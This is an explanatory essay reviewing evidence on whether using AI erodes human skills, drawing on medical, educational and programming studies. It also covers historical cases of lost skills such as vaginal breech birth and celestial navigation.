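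The studies' different lengths might explain their different results. Doctors may search less carefully during their first months with AI and then adapt, and the three-month Polish study would have been too short to show this. The Japanese doctors also gained three more years of experience, which could have offset some harm, and the Japanese study had no comparison group that never used AI. It took place at a single centre, and according to the editorial, some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system.

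Okumura and colleagues matched the 4,712 examinations in the analysis so that the patients seen with and without AI were as similar as possible. Even so, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team replied that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways nobody had measured. Such differences would also make the comparison of detection rates less reliable.

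The three studies don't show that AI has made endoscopists forget how to find adenomas. The drop in the Polish study is large enough to take seriously, but AI may not have caused it, and if it did, inattention is a likelier reason than lost skill. A better trial would randomly assign doctors, not only patients, to work with or without AI. It would test everyone without AI at regular intervals, then take the AI away and track detection each week.

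### Radiologists and wrong advice

The evidence for complacency is much stronger than the evidence for skill loss. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating beside each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

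| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists, who resisted it best, gave the correct rating less than half the time. The experiment shows how people respond to advice, not a loss of skill, because one session is too short for a skill to erode. It probably overstates the problem in hospitals, because the supposed AI made far more mistakes than real systems do and no patient's health depended on the answers.

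People can also be misled when an AI fails to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to mark was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The readers had the skill to find many of these cancers but were less likely to use it when the AI marked nothing. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

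Training in the use of AI may not be enough to protect physicians from its errors. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. Because all the physicians had been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

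Wrong advice from AI may be no more misleading than wrong advice from people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but told some that it came from AI and others that it came from a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. Hospitals have long managed this risk among people by asking for independent second opinions. They could do the same with AI by having doctors record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, which would also give doctors regular practice without help.

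### Trainees

A trainee who relies on AI from the start may never learn to work without it, whereas a senior radiologist who follows bad AI advice can still read a mammogram unaided. The little evidence from colonoscopy, however, suggests that doctors who train with AI may do better at unaided work than those who train without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies and then worked without AI, and the researchers examined the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each did. Those who had trained with AI found an adenoma in 35.5 percent of examinations, against 30.3 percent for the others, and flat growths called sessile lesions in 12.5 percent, against 7.1 percent.

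Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that these doctors learned to look more carefully because they saw frequent alerts during training. They took about nine minutes to inspect the bowel, compared with eight for the others, although more than a third of the timings were missing. The explanation makes sense because an alert, unlike a machine that does all the work and shows only the answer, shows a trainee where to look, and she can check at once whether there is a growth there.

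But the study compared only six doctors, however many patients they saw. Even if AI made no difference, a random split into two groups of three would put the three best doctors in the AI group one time in twenty. The researchers looked back at doctors who had already trained, so differences in talent or teachers could also explain the result.

Trials that measure trainees only while they use AI can't show whether it has eroded their unaided skill. Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, found that trainees in one Austrian hospital detected adenomas in 42.9 percent of examinations with AI, about as often as experts did. In the years before AI, trainees there had detected them in 21.5 percent. The researchers suggest that AI might let trainees work early on without constant supervision. That would be risky if the trainees'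 unaided skill were still near the old level, because the hospital would be removing the supervisors, who are the people most likely to notice the weakness.

Trainees in other fields already use AI, mostly without instruction. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5 percent of medical graduates in training used AI tools for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, while 97.1 percent had received no formal teaching about AI. They also describe an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading explanations written by AI made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation. The confidence of those shown the explanations also no longer matched how often they were right. A fluent explanation of a diagnosis is harder for a trainee to check than a box on an endoscopy screen, because checking the box only requires looking at the bowel underneath it, while checking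 the explanation requires the medical reasoning that the student is still trying to learn.

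## What does AI help do to learning, reasoning and programming?

School students and programmers often ask AI for the kind of help those medical students got, a finished piece of reasoning. Since 2023 researchers have tested the effects of this help in randomised experiments. They randomly choose who gets AI for a practice task, then test everyone without it and compare the scores. Most of these experiments study people who are learning a skill, so a low score usually means that they didn't acquire the skill, rather than that they lost it.

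### Mathematics classes in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had an open chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had a guided tutor that used the same model but had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

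An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the textbook group's average scores and estimates how far the other two groups differed from that group. Together, these figures give the following average scores, as percentages of full marks.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% | 27% |
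| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutor raised them by 127 percent. On the exam, students who had practised with the open chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, a gap of about 5 marks in 100, or 0.2 standard deviations. The tutor's students scored about the same as the textbook group, although their practice scores had been more than twice as high.

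Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was that students used the open chatbot as a crutch. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and they had a reason to ask because practice scores counted towards their final grades. The chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, so it might also have taught students wrong methods. But its errors of logic, by far the most common kind, had no clear effect on how students did on the matching exam problems.

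Students who used the open chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought it had significantly improved their exam scores. A school that judged the tools by students' opinions or practice scores would have concluded that both worked.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot that is always right

Accurate AI can also lower people's scores on work they do without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments of 10 to 15 minutes with 1,222 American adults. Some participants worked with a GPT-5 chatbot that already had the solution to each problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems.

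In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of the last three problems, while those who had worked alone solved 74 percent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. People with AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers, so weaker participants who would have been excluded from the other group stayed in the AI group.

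The second experiment screened everyone before they saw the chatbot, and the gap shrank to 6 points, with the AI group solving 71 percent of the problems and the others 77 percent. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10 percent against 7, but that difference could be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76 percent and skipped 8 percent, while the others solved 89 percent and skipped 1 percent.

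People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so the gap needs another explanation. Part of it may be that the control group had just practised on problems whose answers many in the AI group had copied. The rest may come from reduced effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that people find unaided work more tiresome after getting instant answers. Participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, so giving up didn't reduce their pay. If lack of effort is the cause, the effect is closer to the complacency of pilots and radiologists than to a loss of skill, and the gap might shrink if people earned money for correct answers.

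In the second experiment, the loss was concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. People who had access to AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent, 12 points more than the control group, although both groups had worked alone. They must have been more able or more willing to try, even though all the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less willing to try, so the comparison doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers harmful.

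### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

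The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, gives the average for the group without AI as 67 percent, though the paper's gap of 4.15 points out of 27 implies about 65. The difference is large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some programmers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

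The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while working and fixed them themselves, which was probably good practice. Finding errors is also the skill they would need to check an AI agent's code.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had done.

| How they used AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
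|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and finished almost as quickly as those who handed the whole task to it. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

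Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to keep participants from using AI. In their first trial run, 35 percent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25 percent did so despite a stricter warning. They then switched recruitment platforms and checked the screen recordings. Researchers who test people online without such checks may be counting some AI-assisted work as unaided.

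### Do the losses last?

All three teams tested people straight after they lost access to AI, not weeks later, so the lower scores don't show a lasting or irreversible loss. The damage might be quick to repair. The Turkish students could have repeated a whole session in 90 minutes, though a student who had copied answers for three years would have much more to catch up on.

A few experiments have tested people again after a delay. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports an experiment in which 55 first-year students wrote three short programs using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group got better marks for their code (89 percent against 69) but did worse on a recall test, both immediately afterwards (41 percent against 53) and two days later (39 percent against 52). The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the difference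 arose while they were working. Some of the questions were about details of the students' own programs, so the test partly measured memory of the session rather than programming skill. Bergh and Vassar also cite an early experiment with beginners in Python, in which AI improved their coding but made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

The longest delay between studying and testing was 45 days, in a 2025 trial by Barcaui with 120 students. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that students who had unrestricted use of a chatbot while studying scored 11 percentage points lower on the surprise test than those who had studied in the traditional way.

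Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the computer labs allowed AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students from the labs without AI averaged 56 percent, and those from the AI labs scored 7.2 points higher, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, and graders rated their new, unaided essays higher. The results after a week are only suggestive, because differences that large would arise by chance about 7 or 8 times in 100 if AI had no effect. Some students broke the rules on the first test, more often in the AI group. Leaving out everyone who admitted this cuts the first gain to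 0.15 standard deviations, but nobody broke the rules in the second session.

The studies may disagree partly because their participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct answer on the tests. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, which is closer to how a programmer works under a deadline.

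The undergraduates also spent the same amount of time on the task with or without AI, though those with AI spent slightly more of it reading and searching and less writing. Outside a laboratory, many students would use AI to finish sooner. The experiment therefore shows how AI can affect learning when study time stays the same, but not whether students who have AI will study for as long.

None of these teams gave the weaker group ordinary practice afterwards and recorded how long it took to catch up, so the time needed to relearn a skill half-learned with AI is still a guess. Research on savings suggests that relearning should be faster than learning from scratch, but only if the person did some of the thinking the first time.

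### Tutors that hold back the answer

Contractor and Reyes compared their results with those of 14 other experiments on AI and learning, in which AI raised test scores by 0.19 standard deviations on average. That average combines very different tools and comparisons. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, for example, 274 people practised mathematics. Those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, and those given no help improved by about 2 percent. The Turkish students without AI, by contrast, had a textbook, their notes and a teacher's lesson, so the chatbot was compared with a stronger alternative. Fan adds that one review of mathematics education found signs of substantial publication bias, so disappointing results may have gone unpublished. In another review, of 56 studies, only 21 percent had enough statistical power.

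Six experiments test design more fairly, because they used one AI tool and randomly varied how they steered learners to use it. Contractor and Reyes report that steering people towards doing more of the work themselves raised later test scores in four of the six. The methods included a prompt that withheld answers, a fixed sequence of questions, and a requirement to take notes. Most gains were between 0.13 and 0.22 standard deviations, but one was 0.78. The other two experiments found no benefit. In one, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam results.

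The longest trial of a guided tutor lasted five months. Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, taught Python to high-school students in Taipei and analysed the results of 770 of them. Every student had a chatbot that tended to withhold answers. For half of them, software also chose the difficulty of each new problem, based on signs such as how many serious attempts the student had made at the last one and what they had asked the chatbot. On a written exam without AI, these students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those who had worked through a fixed sequence. Adjusting the difficulty evidently helped, but the trial can't show whether the chatbot did, because every student had one. The Hechinger Report notes that the students were volunteers, and many were highly motivated or had already done some programming.

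How students practise afterwards also matters. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a lesson that began with AI-assisted problems. Students who had to recall the material at intervals did better on the final test than those who used AI to study however they liked.

Giving learners feedback on their own attempts is one of the more promising uses of AI. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided their replies. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. But leaving learners to do more of the thinking doesn't always help. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those given specific instructions by AI had about three times the odds of revising their work as those given only questions to reflect on.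 Many beginners couldn't turn the questions into revisions.

### Is it a matter of who does the thinking?

Most researchers in this field attribute the mixed results to how much of the thinking people still do themselves when they use AI. Contractor and Reyes read their students' ChatGPT conversations and found that 61 percent of AI users had asked only for help with their own work, mostly explanations. A week later, these students scored 0.24 standard deviations above the control group on the test. The 9 percent who had AI do the work for them scored 0.24 below it, but this group probably had fewer than ten people, and the difference could easily be chance.

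The explanation fits the results from Turkey, the fractions experiment and the programmers. In nearly every case, though, people chose how to use AI. Bergh and Vassar cite research in which more capable learners tended to question an AI's suggestions, while struggling learners tended to accept them. The capable learners might have scored higher however they used AI. The experiments that randomly assign learners a tool or an instruction are better evidence, but they can't control how the learners think. Fan therefore calls the explanation a strong candidate that nobody has yet established.

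Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to vary how much people relied on help by changing the points deducted for using it. In their experiment, 124 adults used clues to put six objects in the right order. During the middle part, some could give up a fraction of a point to learn where one object belonged. People with the smaller deduction asked for help about 6.7 times on average, and those with the larger deduction 3.3 times. Once help was removed, all groups were equally accurate, but people who had had the smaller deduction took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who had never had help.

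The price had only a weak effect on how much people improved, and the difference in requests could be due to chance. People who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help tended to improve more. After Wu and colleagues accounted for this, the number of requests made no difference. If the pattern is causal, the engineer from the payment company could keep using her AI agent every day, as long as she first spent some time looking for each fault herself.

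### Workers and Go players who improved

Some people get better at working without AI after using it. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) examined an AI that suggested replies during customer chats. During software outages, agents who had used the AI still handled chats faster than they had before getting it, and the gain was larger for those who had used it longer. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, which were modelled on the work of the company's best agents.

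These agents decided what to send and soon saw how the customer responded, so they got feedback on every suggestion. Their job was also narrow, and the same problems kept coming up. The researchers didn't randomize the outages, and faster chats aren't always better. Still, this is one of the few studies that tested workers on their real job when AI had failed. It suggests that using AI can sometimes reduce the harm from an outage.

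Experience may help people learn from AI, but the evidence is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones, presumably because a senior lawyer can see why a suggested claim is better than her own. But Shen and Tamkin's programmers scored lower with AI at every level of experience, perhaps because the library was new to all of them.

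Less educated people can also benefit from AI help. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which adults had to work out the cause of a business problem and write an email about it, some of them with AI. They were then asked to explain the cause, without AI, to a boss who hadn't read the email. According to Contractor and Reyes, the less educated participants kept some of the gains they had made with AI.

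Professional players of the board game Go have improved since computers overtook them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed millions of professional moves made between 1950 and 2021 and found that the quality of play had changed little for decades but rose after strong AI appeared. Players also tried more new moves. The researchers used a Go program to judge quality, so some of the improvement may be memorised openings that such programs favour. But players who only memorised would not know how to respond once an opponent left the familiar sequence.

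Go players study with AI at home and then compete without it. Every tournament game tests their unaided performance, with a clear result and often prize money. Most office workers never take such a test, so they have less reason to learn from AI's suggestions and may not notice when they stop learning.

### Essays, surveys and fact-checking

The best-known study of AI and writing provides only weak evidence of lasting loss of skill. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays over four months with a chatbot, with a search engine or with neither. The chatbot group had the lowest neural engagement, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. But people can be expected to remember little of a text they didn't write, and lower brain activity during a task doesn't show that the brain has lost any ability. In a final session,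 people who had used the chatbot wrote without it, and their brains still seemed less engaged. Only 18 people took part, about half of them from the chatbot group, so this result is very uncertain.

Surveys can show that AI use is correlated with weaker thinking, but not whether one causes the other. Shen and Tamkin cite two from 2025. Gerlich found that frequent AI users scored worse on critical thinking and offloaded more of their thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may also be keener to use AI. Lee and colleagues found that knowledge workers reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI. But people use tools partly to save effort, and the survey didn't test what the workers could do without AI.

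Few studies have tested whether AI changes how well people judge claims on their own. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which talking to an AI improved people's judgements at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over four weeks. There was no comparison group, so the decline may have come from boredom or from harder claims later on. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that used a task other than fact-checking. AI helped people while they had it, and the researchers detected neither harm nor benefit afterwards.

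### Are students failing to learn in the first place?

To find out whether a generation is missing a skill, researchers need to follow far more people for far longer than any of these experiments did. The companies that run general-purpose chatbots have enough users but don't test their users' skills. Fan reports that in about 47 percent of the exchanges in 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the student gave an instruction and took the output with little discussion. Some of these students may have been skipping practice they needed, and others may have been saving time on things they already knew.

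Better evidence comes from *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper in which Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform that also tests its students. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily solve. Their scores later fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. A general decline in ability or motivation would probably have lowered both. Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education think tank, that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

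A study of Chinese secondary-school students, which Contractor and Reyes cite, supports the same conclusion. Most of the loss in exam scores came from the AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored just as well.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of never-skilling among programmers. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for a style of practice typical of people who rely on AI. Among most users, those who practised more in this style improved more slowly. There was no such link among users who had qualified for elite international contests, and some of those who had started in the AI era did better in contests without AI the more they moved towards this style.

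One explanation is that contests that ban AI select people who use it to practise more and exclude those who have it do their practice exercises for them. But the data are observational, and some programmers may have turned to AI because they were already improving slowly.

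## How can a profession or a society lose a skill for good?

A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets it, because they may all retire without teaching it to newcomers. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members who each work for 40 years, so that 25 retire and 25 join every year. One year it gives a task to a machine and stops teaching newcomers to do it by hand. Ten years later 750 members can still do the task, after 30 years only 250 can, and after 40 years none can.

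The real decline would probably be faster, since unused skills fade and the last people to learn the task had the least practice before the machine took over. Good teachers would run out sooner than people who can barely do the task. Teachers also need cases for beginners to practice on, and the machine now handles nearly all of them.

For most of this period the profession could still choose to revive the skill. After ten years it would have hundreds of possible teachers. After 35 years it would have 125, all within five years of retirement, and once they retired it would have only what they had written down or recorded.

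### What nobody wrote down

Written instructions often leave out part of a skill. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined this problem in the design of nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store in documents and copy. Tacit knowledge is "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

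A beginner can read in a recipe that dough should be kneaded until it is elastic, but has to handle dough to learn when that is. Some tacit knowledge is unwritten only because nobody bothered to record it, and a few interviews could save it. Even experts can't explain other parts of a skill, so learners have to pick them up by working beside someone who has them.

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that physicists on the Manhattan Project expected the hard part of building an atomic bomb to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his colleague Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought its task, designing the bomb, would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

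MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world could in a limited sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons. A later government would still know the physics and that a bomb is possible, but it would have to rediscover much of the engineering. That would delay a new bomb without preventing it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament harder to reverse.

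### Breech birth after 2000

At the end of pregnancy, 3 to 4 percent of babies are breech, meaning they are positioned to be born bottom or feet first. Delivering them vaginally takes skill, because the head comes last and can get stuck.

The Term Breech Trial, published in October 2000 as *Planned caesarean section versus planned vaginal birth for breech presentation at term*, changed how doctors in many countries delivered breech babies. Researchers randomly assigned 2,088 women at 121 centres in 26 countries to a planned caesarean or a planned vaginal birth. In the caesarean group, 1.6 percent of babies died or suffered serious harm, compared with 5.0 percent in the vaginal birth group. In *Mode of term single breech delivery* (2001), the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised that planned vaginal birth "may no longer be appropriate" for a single breech baby at term.

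Later evidence weakened the case for caesareans. Whyte, Hannah and colleagues (2004) followed 923 of the children to the age of two. By then, 3.1 percent of the caesarean group and 2.8 percent of the vaginal birth group had died or had delayed development, a difference that could easily be chance. Critics also argued that many of the vaginal births in the trial had taken place without a sufficiently experienced attendant, in which case the results partly reflected a shortage of skill.

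The American college (ACOG) changed its advice less than five years later, but by then many doctors no longer had the skill to offer a vaginal breech birth safely. In *Mode of term singleton breech delivery* (2006), ACOG accepted that planned vaginal birth might be reasonable under a hospital's own guidelines, but expected most physicians to prefer a caesarean because expertise was diminishing. In *Mode of Term Singleton Breech Delivery* (2018), it noted that fewer practitioners had the skill.

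The shortage soon affected the next generation. *Does vaginal breech delivery have a future despite low volumes for training?* (2018) surveyed 294 Dutch trainees and newly qualified gynaecologists. Of the sixth-year trainees, 65 percent were not yet cleared to manage a vaginal breech birth themselves. More than half of all respondents thought the training programme was inadequate for this purpose.

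Letting the skill decline may still have saved lives. According to Contemporary OB/GYN, infant mortality in the Netherlands fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per 1,000 after doctors there switched to more caesareans. But hospitals still need the skill, because some women arrive in advanced labour with a baby that nobody knew was breech. Staff then have only minutes to act, so any relearning has to happen beforehand. *How safe is it to plan a vaginal breech birth* (Walker, Das and colleagues, 2023) reports that poorly managed vaginal breech births account for 12 percent of obstetric claims for cerebral palsy in England's health service, although only 0.3 percent of births are vaginal breech births.

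### Ten births to become proficient

OptiBreech, a British research programme, has tried to rebuild the skill. *The feasibility of team care for women* (Walker, Spillane and colleagues, 2023) describes its first stage, in which 13 hospitals in England and Wales took part between January 2021 and June 2022. To count as fully proficient, a midwife or doctor had to complete a course, attend at least ten vaginal breech births, including some with complications and three within the past year, and help teach others.

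The researchers originally wanted a fully proficient person at 90 percent of the births. Several hospitals replied that their staff's inexperience would make this difficult or impossible, so the researchers changed the target to someone who had completed the course. Fully proficient staff attended 27 of the 40 vaginal births, and staff who had at least taken the course attended 35.

Walker and colleagues estimate that training a senior midwife with little experience to full proficiency costs £10,213. Nearly half of that pays for her time at ten supervised births. This is a small sum for a large hospital, but the hospital can't buy more births for her to attend. The average hospital recruited 0.71 women a month, and about half of them gave birth vaginally. A trainee who attended all the vaginal births would need almost two and a half years to reach ten. At one of the leading hospitals, the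 first additional member of staff became proficient after 21 months.

Hospitals could shorten this by sending women who want a vaginal breech birth to a few specialist centres. Walker and colleagues cite a Belgian hospital where the vaginal birth rate for breech babies rose from 4.3 to 43.5 percent after it set up a specialist team. A trained reserve at such centres would get far more practice than the same number of people spread across the country, but it would be less help to a woman in another town who learns during labour that her baby is breech.

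The early safety results are encouraging but inconclusive. Among 97 women who had planned a vaginal breech birth at some point, four babies went to a neonatal unit, compared with three among 77 women who had not. Walker, Das and colleagues say that detecting differences in rare outcomes would take thousands of births. More than twenty years after the trial, the programme has recovered some of the skill in some hospitals, but only because experienced practitioners were still there to teach it.

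### Steering by the stars

The US Navy recovered celestial navigation much more easily. This is a way to find a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant, and satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, reports that the programme that trains officers at civilian universities stopped teaching it in 2000 and the Naval Academy followed in 2006. The Los Angeles Times (2015) instead dates the Academy's decision to the late 1990s. Both accounts could be right if the Academy first cut the full course and later dropped the rest.

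KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that the Navy also ended celestial navigation training in the fleet in 2006, but brought it back for ship navigators in 2011. The Academy reinstated brief lessons in 2015, and the Navy began rebuilding a course for enlisted sailors. The Navy's main reason was the threat of cyberattacks on the computers that ships had come to depend on, which had "no backup," according to Ryan Rogers, who helped run the Academy's navigation department.

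The services revived training in celestial navigation to different degrees. Ocean Navigator reports that the Navy's surface warfare school gave officers 26 hours of lessons and sextant practice, while the Naval Academy taught far less in the classroom. The U.S. Navy says that nearly 600 Academy students also get some practical experience on training boats each summer. The Coast Guard Academy dropped the subject from 2005 to 2008, then restored it within a broader course, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. These accounts describe the training but include no measure of how accurately a newly trained officer can fix a ship's position.

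The Navy had several advantages over the maternity hospitals. Ship navigators went only five years without training, so many officers who had learned the method were still serving. Most of the method can be written down as tables and arithmetic. Holding a sextant steady on a rolling deck takes practice, but a trainee can get that on any clear night, whereas a trainee midwife has to wait for a breech birth. Navigators can also check their results against GPS while it still works.

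### An accounting firm without its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 the firm adopted software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The software calculated how much value each asset lost, under both accounting and tax rules, and produced the tax reports. The law gives little practical guidance on reconciling the two sets of rules, so accountants learn this mainly by doing it.

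As precautions, the firm had made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and passing on what she or he learned, and the software could display explanations of its calculations. But the software was so reliable that the other accountants rarely opened these explanations, and they submitted its reports without checking them. One of them recalled not paying attention during the training sessions. Managers saw that the work was going well and didn't press the accountants to change.

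In 2015 the managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's computing. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and the designated expert, unhappy with the decision, soon left. Nobody else knew everything the old software had done, so the accountants couldn't ask for the same functions in the new system. They also didn't notice that one step was missing, the allocation of differences between accounting and tax depreciation. Months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why the balance sheets didn't match.

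To correct the errors, the firm hired consultants from the company that made the old software. The accountants studied tax law, consulted colleagues in other departments and worked out the software's logic from old client records, which they could still open. Managers made training compulsory and had staff write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

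*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, adds that one of the accountants had never done this work before the software arrived, so she was learning it for the first time while her colleague had to relearn it. The earlier paper says the firm had used the software for more than a decade, while the later one says seven years. Both studies relied on interviews with a handful of affected staff and did not test anyone's skills, so the evidence of improvement is what the staff and their managers reported.

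Frimpong (2026) cites this case in *AI Debris* to argue that human ability doesn't return by itself when an organisation withdraws an AI system. That is right, but the case also shows that a firm can recover within a few years if other people still have the skill, as the consultants and the manager of the accountants' department did. If every accounting firm in the country had used the same software for thirty years, the consultants might be the only people left who understood the work, and they could charge whatever they liked.

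### Did Tasmania lose its technology?

The best-known theory of how a society loses skills comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), he argued that the Aboriginal people of Tasmania had lost skills because there were too few of them. Rising seas had cut them off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, there were perhaps 4,000 Tasmanians. They had no bone tools, fitted winter clothing or fish hooks, although their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish.

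In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then somebody gets lucky and does better. A large group has more of these lucky learners, and the next generation copies the best of them. If *N* is the number of learners, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*),

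where *α* measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original and *β* measures how much the copies vary. Suppose *β* is 1. A fairly simple skill with *α* = 6 then needs about 230 learners to survive at its present level, while a harder one with *α* = 8 needs about 1,700. If the group shrinks below that size, the skill gets a little worse in each generation, although everyone is still trying to learn it.

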